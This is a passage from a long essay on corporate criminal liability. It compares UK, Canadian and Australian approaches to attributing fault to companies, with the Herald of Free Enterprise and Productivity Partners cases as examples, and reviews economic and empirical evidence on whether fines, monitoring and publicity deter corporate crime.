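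The judge at the Herald trial refused to add up faults in this way. Adding up faults works better for negligence than for intent, because negligence is a shortfall from a standard and small shortfalls can combine into a large one. A crewman sleeping on duty and the lack of anyone to check on him would each matter less alone, but a company that allows both has no dependable way of closing its ship's doors.

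A court applying section 12.4 could count the lack of communication between engineers and sales staff against the boiler company, but only for a crime of negligence, and fraud isn't one. The section also covers only federal crimes, and most deaths at work in Australia fall under state law.

### Deaths caused by bad management

Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach, but no senior manager has to be personally guilty of anything. The jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, and may consider whether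 attitudes or accepted practices within it encouraged the breach.

A trial of P&O under this Act would have centred on its directors, who had never asked what orders they should give to keep their ships safe. The company could still have argued that nobody in the trade did more. That argument would be weaker than it was in 1990, because the standard a jury can reasonably expect of a shipping line may be higher than the usual practice in the trade.

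In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees, became the first company convicted under the Act. Alexander Wright, a young geologist at the company, was taking soil samples in a pit about three and a half metres deep when the unsupported sides collapsed and killed him. Industry guidance was to stay out of unsupported pits deeper than 1.2 metres. The judge fined the company £385,000, more than its annual turnover. Prosecutors had also charged its managing director with manslaughter, but the court halted his case because he was too ill to stand trial.

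Since one man ran the company, a court might have convicted it under the old law too. Most later cases were similar. Prosecutors won roughly thirty convictions in the Act's first fifteen years, nearly all against small or medium-sized firms, and none against a company on the scale of P&O. This is probably partly because the Act's requirement about senior management is much harder to meet when several layers of managers separate the board from the site than when the boss visits every day. Prosecutors can also charge a large company with an ordinary safety offence, as they did after the Southall crash, and leave it to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

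Canada passed its own law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992. Section 22.1 of its Criminal Code, in force since 2004, covers crimes of negligence and requires fault at two levels. At the lower level, one of the company's representatives must have committed the crime, or several must have done things that would have been a crime if one person had done them all. At the upper level, the senior officer responsible for that part of the business must have departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the crime. If several senior officers were responsible, the court can consider them collectively.

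This approach fits the Herald case well. A court could combine the assistant bosun's absence with the chief officer's failure to check, and then ask whether the managers and directors had together fallen well below a proper standard. A careful company would not be convicted for its crew's mistake, because carelessness at the lower level is not enough.

Canadian courts have rarely had reason to use the provision in this way. In the best-known case, six men employed by or working for Metron Construction boarded a hanging platform high on a Toronto apartment block on Christmas Eve 2009, with lifelines for only two of them. The platform broke, and four men died, including the site supervisor who had let everyone board. Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, accepting that the supervisor was a senior officer, and an appeal court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000. The supervisor's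 own conduct was enough to convict the company, so there was no need to combine it with anyone else's. The rule also does not cover crimes of intent. For those, a senior officer must take part in the crime, direct others to do it, or know about it and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it.

### Australia's corporate culture provisions

Section 12.3 of the Australian Code is more ambitious, since it deals with intention, knowledge and recklessness. A company has the required state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. One way to prove this is to show that the board or a high managerial agent authorised or committed it, much as under the Model Penal Code. But prosecutors can also prove either of the following:

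- a corporate culture existed that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the law in question;
- the company failed to create and maintain a corporate culture that required compliance.

The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part of it where the activity took place. Courts may consider whether the employee who committed the offence had reasonable grounds to believe that a senior manager would have allowed it. A prosecutor can therefore rely on the unwritten rules of a sales office, for example, even if its written rules forbid the conduct.

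Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions remove the need for a guilty individual. The criminal law scholar Eric Colvin thinks they do, so a company's culture can amount to intention even if nobody in the company had that intention. The Attorney-General's Department rejects this reading in *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*. It gives the example of a construction company that tolerates unsafe work, where a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence. If a poor culture could also amount to intention or recklessness, the same evidence might make the company guilty of murder. According to the department, only the crane driver's state of mind distinguishes the two crimes.

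This is a good argument against using a company's failure to build a better culture as proof that it intended to kill. It is less persuasive where the culture encourages the crime itself, as when a firm's bonuses, training and jokes all push staff to bribe officials. But the department's reading has a serious drawback. If some employee must have had the guilty state of mind, section 12.3 only replaces the question of the employee's rank with a question about culture, and the boiler company again escapes liability.

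The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) tried to settle the disagreement in *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020). It proposed amending the section so that a company need only have authorised or permitted the physical part of the offence, not a complete offence by somebody else. It also wanted to repeal the provision about failing to create a culture of compliance, because it thought prosecutors should not have to prove a negative beyond reasonable doubt. As an alternative, it offered the government a rule under which any employee's guilty state of mind counts as the company's unless the company proves it took reasonable precautions. That rule is easier to use, but it does not cover fault scattered across several employees.

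The provisions have applied to federal crimes since 2001, except where Parliament has excluded them, but the ALRC found few examples of their use. One prosecution that relied on them, *R v Potter & Mures Fishing* (2015), was for a crime that required dishonesty. The Attorney-General's Department had expected the provisions to cover dishonesty, since the Code defines it partly in terms of knowledge. But the Tasmanian judge held that section 12.3 covers only intention, knowledge and recklessness, and that the company had no case to answer. When England's Law Commission looked at the Australian model in 2022, no court had decided a case on the basis of a company's culture.

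One reason is that Parliament excluded the provisions from many statutes, including much of financial services law, and gave prosecutors more familiar rules instead. The trade magazine *04:05 Issue 7* reports that the provisions now apply under the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment statute, after previously being excluded. Prosecutors may get more chances to test them in cases about underpaid wages.

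Another reason is that culture is vague. The statutory definition covers things as different as written rules and attitudes. When Australian inquiries investigated Crown's casinos, the consultancy Deloitte assessed the company's culture partly by surveying and interviewing staff about what working there was like. Another expert concentrated on the rules and practices in the parts of the business where the misconduct had happened. A company could do well on one assessment and badly on the other. The narrower approach is better for a criminal trial, because jurors can examine a practice and decide whether it led to the crime. Australian judges already do something similar when they set civil penalties. To decide whether a company has a culture of compliance, they look for training programmes and for discipline after earlier breaches.

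### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has tried to make this more precise with a theory she calls systems intentionality. A company has no mind, so it keeps its plans in procedures, incentives, software and habits. She claims that these systems both reveal the company's intentions and constitute them.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. Just by watching, we can tell that the cook means to bake a cake and knows what flour is. As long as the steps happen as planned, the result shows what the cook intended, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper beats the eggs while thinking about something else or even trying to ruin the cake. A company's employees are like the helper, and its automated processes are like the food processor.

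The steps a system leaves out count as well. If a cook claims to be baking a cake but keeps producing pancakes, we conclude that pancakes were the aim. The cook can answer that the oven broke, but Bant would require proof, and she thinks this explanation becomes harder to believe each time the same thing happens and nobody changes the recipe. In an editorial for ANZSOG, a school of government, she applied this reasoning to companies that explain systematic wrongdoing as a series of administrative errors.

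The High Court of Australia considered these ideas in *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which taught vocational courses online. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid tuition fees to the college, and each student owed the government the fees plus a 20% loan fee. The debt arose on a fixed date in each unit of study, even if the student had done no work.

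Recruiting agents sometimes signed up people who did not understand what they were joining, or could not do the course. The college had two controls against this. Its staff phoned new students to check the enrolment, and before students' debts arose, it withdrew those who showed no sign of studying. It dropped both controls in September 2015. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery puts the fees the college claimed for unwitting or unsuitable students at about $54 million. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the college had known of the risks that the controls reduced.

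The blog post *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) notes that the college appealed partly on the ground that it had not intended the risks to come about. All seven judges found against it. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and inferred the college's intention from what it had changed. Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* reproduces her reasoning that the college, to make more money, had removed controls it knew protected students.

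Justice Edelman reached a similar conclusion separately, and his definition of intention helps to test her conclusion. He held that people intend what they choose as an end or as a means to an end, but not everything they foresee. Someone who flies to Manchester to escape a pursuer intends to go to Manchester, even if they dislike the place. The college's end was profit. Dropping the controls raised its profit largely by keeping people enrolled who would otherwise have been removed. Those enrolments were a means to the profit, so it makes sense to call them intended.

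P&O's case was different because the company gained nothing from sailing with the doors open. It did save time by not requiring anyone to check them, but the crew closed them on nearly every crossing. Under Bant's approach, P&O could fairly say that its system had failed. The boiler company might be able to say the same about the first cold winter. If complaints then came in and it kept giving customers the same assurance, the false assurance would start to look like part of the system. But by then somebody must have read the complaints, and a prosecutor might well be able to find an individual who was guilty in the ordinary way.

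The case is a weaker precedent than it may appear. It was a civil case about unconscionable conduct under consumer law, so the judges did not have to decide what would count as a crime. The courts also found that an individual, the college's acting chief executive Blake Wills, had known the essential facts and taken part. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as also supporting Justice Gordon's approach. Justice Steward agreed with her reasons for finding the conduct unconscionable, but most of his own judgment was about whether such conduct must involve serious moral wrongdoing. Bant herself describes the court's endorsement as "necessarily partial and constrained".

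Edelman and Bant also disagree about which systems belong to the company. Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant thinks this would let a company avoid liability by claiming that its senior officers did not know of a practice, even if it had trained and promoted people to follow that practice for years. She would also count practices that developed informally. That closes the loophole, but if every settled habit in a branch office counted, the company would be treated as intending any habit it had been slow to stop. It seems better to count an informal practice only if the company encouraged it through training, bonuses or promotions, because the company has then done more than fail to notice it.

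### Asking jurors to judge a company as they judge a person

Jurors cannot observe a human defendant's intent, so they infer it from the defendant's conduct and the circumstances. In *Corporate Criminal Minds*, Diamantis (2016) proposes that they do the same for companies. They would consider a company's conduct as a whole, rather than employee by employee, and decide which state of mind best explains it.

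One of Diamantis's examples is General Motors, which admitted in 2015 that it had hidden a fatal flaw in its cars' ignition switches. Prosecutors reached a $900 million agreement with the company but charged no employees, explaining that criminal intent can be hard to prove. To an outsider, a company that knows of a deadly defect and keeps quiet looks as guilty as a person who does the same. Diamantis cites cognitive science research showing that people judge groups using the same mental processes they use to judge individuals. He therefore thinks jurors could apply the existing definitions of intent and knowledge to companies without a theory of what companies are. Caroline Bradley called the argument "elegant in its simplicity" in a favourable review of the article for Jotwell.

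Diamantis's proposal is simple partly because it leaves the hardest step to the jury. The research shows that people readily see minds in companies, but it doesn't show that they are right to. To an outsider, the company in the last section that gave the government a false certificate seems to have lied. Once its lawyers explain that the employee who signed the certificate never spoke to the one who knew the truth, jurors need to know whether this ignorance is an excuse, and the proposal gives them little help. Jurors may also tend to see intent in any result that is bad enough. Diamantis's method seems most reliable when the conduct lasted for years and the company kept benefiting from it, and in those cases Bant's method would usually give the same answer.

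### Fault shown after the harm

The Australian scholars Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite proposed judging a company partly by how it responds after causing harm. Under their idea of reactive fault, prosecutors first show that people acting for the company did what the law forbids. The court can then require the company to investigate, discipline those responsible and correct whatever allowed it to happen. A company that fails to respond properly is at fault for that failure, whatever anyone in it was thinking at the time of the original harm. The philosopher Peter French made a related moral argument in 1984 about the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand airliner on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. He thought that someone who causes harm unintentionally and then carries on as before becomes answerable for the original harm too.

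This approach is appealing because a reaction is much easier to attribute to a company than the original act. After a disaster, the problem is on the board's agenda and the facts are no longer scattered. The directors have to decide how to respond, and they can't plausibly say that nobody told them.

P&O's ferries illustrate both the strength and the limits of reactive fault. In October 1983 the Pride of Free Enterprise, the Herald's sister ship, left Dover with her bow and stern doors open because her assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Captains later asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore treated the request as a joke. This was a very bad reaction, but nobody had died, so a prosecutor would have struggled to find a crime for the company to react to. After the Herald capsized, the company fitted lights to the remaining ships of the class within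 days. A court that looked only at the response to the disaster would have judged P&O fairly favourably.

Reactive fault works best for repeated offences, and for near misses that the law already requires the company to report and correct. Using it to convict a company of the original crime conflicts with the old principle that the guilty mind must exist when the defendant does the guilty act. Fisse and Braithwaite could answer that the company's later failure to correct the problem is a wrong of its own, but then it would be more honest to make that failure a separate crime.

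### Failing to prevent someone else's crime

The UK has also created failure-to-prevent offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. A company is guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or someone performing services for it, commits one of these crimes and the company can't prove that it had proper procedures to prevent it.

| | Bribery | Tax evasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
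| Statute | Bribery Act 2010 | Criminal Finances Act 2017 | Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force for this offence from 1 September 2025 |
| What the associated person must do | Bribe someone | Criminally help another person evade tax | Commit one of a list of frauds |
| Intended benefit | To win or keep business, or an advantage in business, for the company | None required | To the company, or to clients the person serves on its behalf |
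| Size of company | Any | Any | Large only, meaning at least two of: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million |
| Defence | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable procedures, or it was reasonable to have none |

The prosecution has to prove the associated person's crime beyond reasonable doubt, although that person doesn't have to be convicted. The company then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that it had the required procedures. The prosecution doesn't have to show that a director knew anything. The offender can be a junior salesman or an outside contractor, whereas the senior manager test depends on how important the offender was.

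Failure-to-prevent offences make it much easier to connect a company to a guilty person, but they do not solve the Herald problem, because they still require a guilty person. The boiler company would not be liable for failing to prevent fraud, since its engineer and its sales director were both honest and there was no fraud to prevent.

Official guidance describes reasonable procedures under six headings, which for fraud are top-level commitment, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication and monitoring. In practice, a company should work out where fraud is likely, put checks there, train the people involved and find out whether the checks work. A bank would need different checks from a chain of garden centres. Following the guidance does not guarantee an acquittal, but a company that never assessed its risks will rarely have a good defence.

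Juries have seldom had to decide whether procedures were good enough, because large companies accused of failing to prevent bribery have usually settled. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about thirty employees, was the first to contest the question at trial. Its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered this, stopped a further payment and reported it to the police. At the trial in 2018, the company argued that a small firm in an open-plan office did not need elaborate rules to tell its staff not to pay bribes. Its contracts also had clauses against bribery. The jury convicted it anyway. By then the company had no assets, and the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without a penalty.

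A test of reactive fault would have favoured Skansen, which did nearly everything one could ask after discovering the crime. But its procedures beforehand depended on the honesty of the man who paid the bribes. The verdict was probably right under the statute, but it gives other companies little encouragement to report crimes they discover to the police.

### Compliance for show

A company that can escape conviction by pointing to its procedures has a reason to produce impressive documents, whether or not anyone follows them. The Bank of New England's rules on reporting cash, for example, were adequate only on paper. A court therefore needs to be able to tell a real compliance programme from one that is only for show. The next section discusses whether such programmes reduce crime.

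A court can often tell whether a company follows its written policy by looking at what people did. It can ask whether the company ever refused anyone a deal because of the policy, whether the compliance officer could overrule the head of sales, and what happened to the last person who complained. The Australian rule about what employees reasonably expected their managers to allow also directs attention to how the company worked in practice. Bant argues in an editorial for ANZSOG that a policy the company doesn't follow may mislead the public about its intentions, which could itself be unlawful.

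The danger is greater in settlement talks, where no jury hears from the head of sales. Prosecutors mostly see what the company's lawyers give them, and a multinational can produce far more documentation than a firm of thirty people. A small firm whose owner personally checks every invoice might have a better system but fewer records to prove it.

### Who has to prove what

Making a company prove its own innocence, as failure-to-prevent offences do, is a serious step in a criminal trial. Suppose jurors think there is a 45% chance that a company's procedures were reasonable. Under a failure-to-prevent offence they have to convict, because the company must show that its procedures were more likely than not reasonable. If the prosecution had to prove that the procedures were unreasonable, the jurors would have to acquit, because a 55% chance of guilt is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

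English courts allow Parliament to reverse the burden of proof where this is reasonable and proportionate. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the reversed burden in health and safety law because the defendant had chosen to enter a regulated activity, knew best what precautions had been taken, and could not go to prison for the offence. The same points apply to a company accused of failing to prevent fraud. The company has the training records and audit reports, and the prosecution must first prove that someone acting for the company committed a crime.

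But the company bears the burden of proof on the issue that matters most in deciding whether it is to blame. A salesman's fraud shows that the salesman is guilty. The company deserves condemnation only if it should have done more to stop him, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that. Newspaper readers also won't easily distinguish a conviction for failing to prevent fraud from a conviction for fraud. The argument from *Davies* is stronger for a minor regulatory offence than for one that Parliament created partly to condemn large companies.

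As a compromise, the law could require the company only to produce evidence that its procedures were reasonable. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were not. The company would still have to disclose its records, and jurors who were unsure would acquit. Prosecutors would lose some cases they now win or settle. The offence of corporate manslaughter already puts the whole burden of proof on prosecutors, and they have rarely charged a large company with it.

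## Whether corporate liability changes what companies do

Legislators who create failure-to-prevent offences assume that a company facing conviction will take precautions it would otherwise skip. Judges made the same assumption when they upheld the American rule that any employee's crime can be attributed to the company. Economists have worked out when the threat of punishment should improve a company's behaviour and when it should backfire. Researchers studying what companies actually do have much better evidence about the effects of bad publicity than about the effects of fines, and almost none about the effects of the rules that decide whose guilt counts as the company's.

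### The price of a crime

The standard model comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. A company compares what it would gain from a crime with the fine it would pay, multiplied by the chance of being caught and convicted. If *G* is the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of conviction, the crime does not pay when

*pF* > *G*, which is the same as *F* > *G*/*p*.

If a crime earns a company $1 million and the chance of conviction is one in four, the fine has to be more than $4 million to make the crime unprofitable on average. A fine that only takes back the profit is much too low, because the company keeps the profit three times out of four.

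This model treats the company as one decision-maker, which is reasonable when a board decides to fix prices. But employees often commit crimes without asking the board, and the company can only make those crimes harder or riskier to commit. A fine then works indirectly, by giving the company a reason to control its staff.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that corporate liability can discourage a firm from monitoring its employees. Suppose that brokers at an investment firm commit ten frauds a year against customers. The authorities detect one in ten and fine the firm $1 million for each fraud they detect. Recording the brokers' phone calls would deter some of them and cut the number of frauds to six, but it would also raise the chance of detection to one in two. The firm's expected fines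 would rise from $1 million a year to $3 million.

| | Without recording | With recording |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds per year | 10 | 6 |
| Chance that the authorities detect each one | 10% | 50% |
| Frauds detected, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Expected fines at $1 million each | $1 million | $3 million |

Recording calls prevents four frauds but leaves the firm $2 million a year worse off, before it pays for any equipment. A higher fine increases the loss. At $10 million per fraud, the firm expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't record calls and $30 million if it does.

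Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that monitoring deters some offences but exposes the company to more liability for the rest. The company's expected fines fall only if the number of offences drops by a larger factor than the chance of detection rises. In the example, detection becomes five times as likely, so recording would have to cut the frauds from ten to fewer than two.

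Prosecutors can demand the firm's recordings, and an American company cannot refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, an investment firm that prosecutors investigated in the 1980s using its trading records and tapes of its traders' phone calls.

Strict liability gives companies a good reason to adopt precautions that make wrongdoing harder without giving a prosecutor more evidence, such as a second signature on every payment or a lock on a medicine cupboard. It works badly for monitoring, investigating and reporting, because these make detection more likely. An AI company faces the same problem when it decides how closely to look for incidents and whether to disclose them.

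One remedy is to fine firms less if they monitor their staff and report what they find. With six frauds a year and a 50% chance of detecting each, the firm expects to pay three fines a year. To leave it no worse off for monitoring, those fines can total at most $1 million, or about $333,000 each. If the recordings cost $200,000 a year, the limit falls to about $267,000 each.

This gets the firm to monitor, but the firm then pays too little for the fraud that remains. Suppose each fraud costs customers $500,000. The six remaining frauds do $3 million of harm, but the firm expects to pay only about $800,000 for them. Because the firm doesn't bear the rest of the loss, it will do more business than is worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted.

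Arlen and Kraakman would therefore set a high fine and reduce it for good behaviour, but keep it high enough that the company still pays for the harm. In this example, a firm that monitored and reported would pay $1 million per detected fraud ($500,000 of harm divided by the 50% chance of detection). A firm that did neither would have to pay more than $3.2 million, because that is what the careful firm spends in a year on fines and recordings.

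The reduction would also make the firm's warnings to its staff more credible. Brokers may doubt that anyone will listen to the tapes. They may also think that a firm facing the full fine will keep quiet about any fraud it discovers. If keeping quiet more than triples the fine, brokers have to expect the firm to report them.

On this analysis, the UK's senior manager test gives companies poor incentives to look for crimes by their senior managers, because good compliance is no defence. Under the failure-to-prevent offences, by contrast, a company with reasonable procedures pays nothing for the crimes that still happen. This encourages monitoring if courts can tell which procedures are reasonable, but Arlen and Kraakman worry that courts often can't. American federal law is closest to what they recommend, because since 1991 its sentencing guidelines have reduced the fines of guilty companies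 that have compliance programmes or report their crimes, though they thought the reductions were badly designed.

Arlen's argument shows that strict liability can discourage monitoring, but not how often it does. That depends on how much monitoring raises the chance of detection at real companies, and there is little data on this.

### Fines that a company cannot pay

A fine also has a ceiling, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this the deterrence trap. Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of conviction. Becker's formula, which divides the gain by the chance of conviction, requires a fine of $12.5 million. But the company can lose at most $10 million, so its expected loss is at most $800,000, which is less than the gain. The threat of prison could deter an individual in the same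 position, but a company can't be imprisoned.

The trap matters most for crimes that are easy to hide. Coffee thought price-fixing was unusually easy to discover, because it involves several companies and many employees, and produces suspiciously similar prices. By contrast, someone who buys a toxic product may never learn what made them ill, and illegally dumped waste can last for decades with no sign of who dumped it.

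The trap also weakens Arlen and Kraakman's solution, which depends on threatening careless firms with a much larger fine. A brokerage with $2 million in assets can lose no more from a $3.2 million fine than from a $2 million one.

Large companies can usually afford their fines, and Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that the fines are too small to deter them. He cites the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School studied the internal records of several large multinationals and estimated that each recorded at least two cases of misconduct a week, far more than public enforcement data suggest. Neither figure proves that corporate crime is profitable. The gains from the crimes may also have been a tiny share of the companies' value, and much of the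 misconduct that companies record internally would not interest a prosecutor.

Coffee also compares fines with gains, but his figures look doubtful. He reports that the French bank BNP Paribas, fined a record $8.9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions, paid only about 30 cents for each dollar it had gained. That would put its gains at around $30 billion, which is more plausible as the value of the payments it handled than as its profit on them. He also reports that Standard Chartered, a British bank, gained $7 billion by hiding transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million in penalties. But when New York's banking regulator accused the bank in 2012, it put the bank's fees from those transactions in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By that figure, the penalties were roughly the size of the gain, which is still too little under Becker's formula unless the bank was almost certain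 to be caught.

Coffee acknowledges that judges have reasons not to impose larger fines. If Standard Chartered really gained $7 billion and had a 25% chance of being caught, a fine would need to be $28 billion to deter it, and would probably bankrupt it. Defence lawyers tell judges that large fines will close plants and eliminate jobs, and they are sometimes right. Coffee's long-standing answer is an "equity fine", which the company pays by issuing new shares. This dilutes the existing shareholders but takes no cash out of the business, so it should do less harm to employees and creditors. It also lets a court set a fine larger than the company's available cash, up to its whole market value.

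### What enforcement does

The most thorough attempt to measure deterrence is a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of laws, punishments, regulation and combinations of these. They accepted almost any quantitative design, including experiments in which managers say what they would do in an imagined situation, before-and-after comparisons, and simple correlations.

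For studies that compare two groups of companies, such as inspected and uninspected ones, they calculated the difference in offending, measured in standard deviations. For studies that relate quantities, such as the number of inspections and the number of violations, they calculated a correlation. The table gives separate averages for the two kinds, using studies of companies at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

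| | Difference between two groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 0.02 (5 studies), borderline | Too few studies |
| Punishment | 0.20 (5 studies), not significant | 0.08 (10 studies), not significant |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 0.87 (8 studies), significant | −0.06 (18 studies), not significant |
| Combined measures | Too few studies | 0.11 (6 studies), significant |

Laws have almost no effect on corporate offending. Punishment seems to reduce it slightly, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Combined measures have the most consistent effect, though the correlation is only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the differences in offending between companies.

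The results for regulation conflict. A difference of 0.87 standard deviations is large, but correlational studies found, on average, slightly more offending where there was more regulation. Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some companies into defiance. A simpler explanation is that inspectors go where they expect violations, and more frequent inspections uncover more of them. Either effect would make inspections look harmful even if they reduced offending.

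Only a few studies followed companies over time, and their results were inconclusive. Two studies of punishment found slightly more offending afterwards on average, and six studies of regulation had mixed results. None of the average effects was statistically significant.

Two years later, four members of the team published a second analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and reached similar results. Regulation was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combined measures reduced it consistently. They recommended regular inspections together with efforts to educate the industry, and thought a mixture of interventions would probably have the biggest effect.

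CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates methods of reducing crime, relied on the 2014 review but reached a harsher verdict, rating corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective". "Unproven" would describe the evidence better. For regulation, the rating is based only on the 18 studies that used correlations and leaves out the eight that found a large benefit. It also doesn't cover combined measures.

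The quality of the research is a bigger problem than the averages. Simpson and colleagues found that punishment looked less effective in experiments than in weaker designs, and less effective when researchers controlled for other differences between companies. Older studies also tended to find more deterrence, perhaps because they were less rigorous. Better research might therefore find even smaller effects. But studies that use official records can miss a real benefit, because those records include only detected offences. If a crackdown halves the number of offences and doubles the share that are detected, the official figures stay the same.

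The offences in these studies also differ from the ones that have given courts trouble. Almost half of the effect sizes concern environmental violations, and fewer than a third concern financial offences. A regulator can usually penalise a company for a spill without proving what anyone there was thinking. It isn't clear that results from such cases apply to fraud.

A handbook chapter also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021) draws heavily on the same research and reaches gloomier conclusions. It concludes that new laws alone are ineffective and that fines seem to work only when they are very high, and then only for a short time. Simpson and colleagues had meant to update their review every five years, and *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) set out a plan for doing so. The new review does not seem to have appeared, and a database of policy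 research still lists it as ongoing.

### What publicity does

The best study avoids most of these problems. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), began to issue press releases about employers it had penalised. It did so mainly when the penalties came to at least $40,000, and it did not announce the policy. An employer penalised $41,000 was probably much like one penalised $39,000, but was far more likely to be the subject of a press release.

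Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how press releases affected other workplaces nearby. Those workplaces went on to break fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In a later talk on the study, Johnson (2022) said the effect reached employers in the same industry up to 50 kilometres away.

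Employers on either side of the cutoff had all been inspected and had received similar penalties, so the comparison separates the effect of publicity from that of the penalty. The publicity may still have worked partly by reminding other employers that OSHA imposes penalties, though Johnson's evidence suggests that they mostly wanted to avoid trouble with their own workers. The effect was larger where local newspapers were strong, and much larger where more workers belonged to unions. According to an American Economic Association article, the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the method, but workers' posts on social media might take their place.

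For large public companies, researchers have mostly looked at share prices. Coffee found that prices almost never fall when the authorities announce a penalty, even a record one, and more often rise. Investors react to the crime earlier, as the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993, when the press first reports a likely case and the share price falls. By the time a company is sentenced, investors have had months or years to guess the fine, and they may be relieved that the case is over.

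Karpoff and two colleagues later tried to estimate how much of the loss came from damaged reputation. They studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, which they defined as lower future sales and higher borrowing and contracting costs, was more than seven and a half times the total legal penalties.

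Reputational losses depend on who the victims are. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly found that the fall in a company's market value was about the size of its legal penalties, so almost none of it came from damage to reputation. Investors who have been lied to can charge the company more for its next loan. People living downstream of a factory are usually not its customers or lenders, so they have no similar way to punish it. Reputation is therefore a poor substitute for law when a company harms people who do no business with it.

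It is also hard to tell how much of a fall in a company's share price is punishment and how much is correction. If the company's accounts were false, its shares were overpriced, and some of the fall only brings them to the right level. Karpoff and his colleagues tried to subtract this part, but Coffee points out that a falling share price may simply mean investors now expect the company to earn less.

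### Arthur Andersen

The idea that a conviction can destroy a company comes largely from the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. In autumn 2001, as the SEC began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

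The trial also raised the question of whose guilt makes a company guilty. The judge told the jurors that they did not have to agree on which employee had acted corruptly, as long as each of them believed that somebody had. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when Andersen had no business left. It did so for a different reason: the judge had not made clear that jurors had to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

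Prosecutors and defence lawyers often cite Andersen as a reason to settle with companies instead of convicting them. In a 2013 article, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff tested whether convictions destroy companies, and found that no publicly traded company had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Andersen was an unusual defendant because a convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies, and auditors depend heavily on their reputation. Its clients had also begun to leave before the trial.

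Markoff's finding shows that most convictions are survivable, but it may understate the danger of conviction. Prosecutors choose which companies to convict, and they may have settled with those most likely to collapse. Those companies might not all survive if prosecutors convicted every company instead.

### Settling without a conviction

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges against a company but suspend them while it meets the agreed conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges at all. These agreements became common in the United States after Andersen's collapse. *The evolution of corporate criminal settlements* (Alexander, 2015) reports that public companies settled 11 criminal cases, including by guilty plea, in 1997 and about four times as many in 2011.

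The Justice Department argued in 2012 that deferred prosecution agreements deter crime. It cited companies that had changed dramatically after signing them, but called this evidence "anecdotal". Mike Koehler, a law professor, said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Do Deferred Prosecution Agreements Deter?* that nobody knows whether the agreements deter crime.

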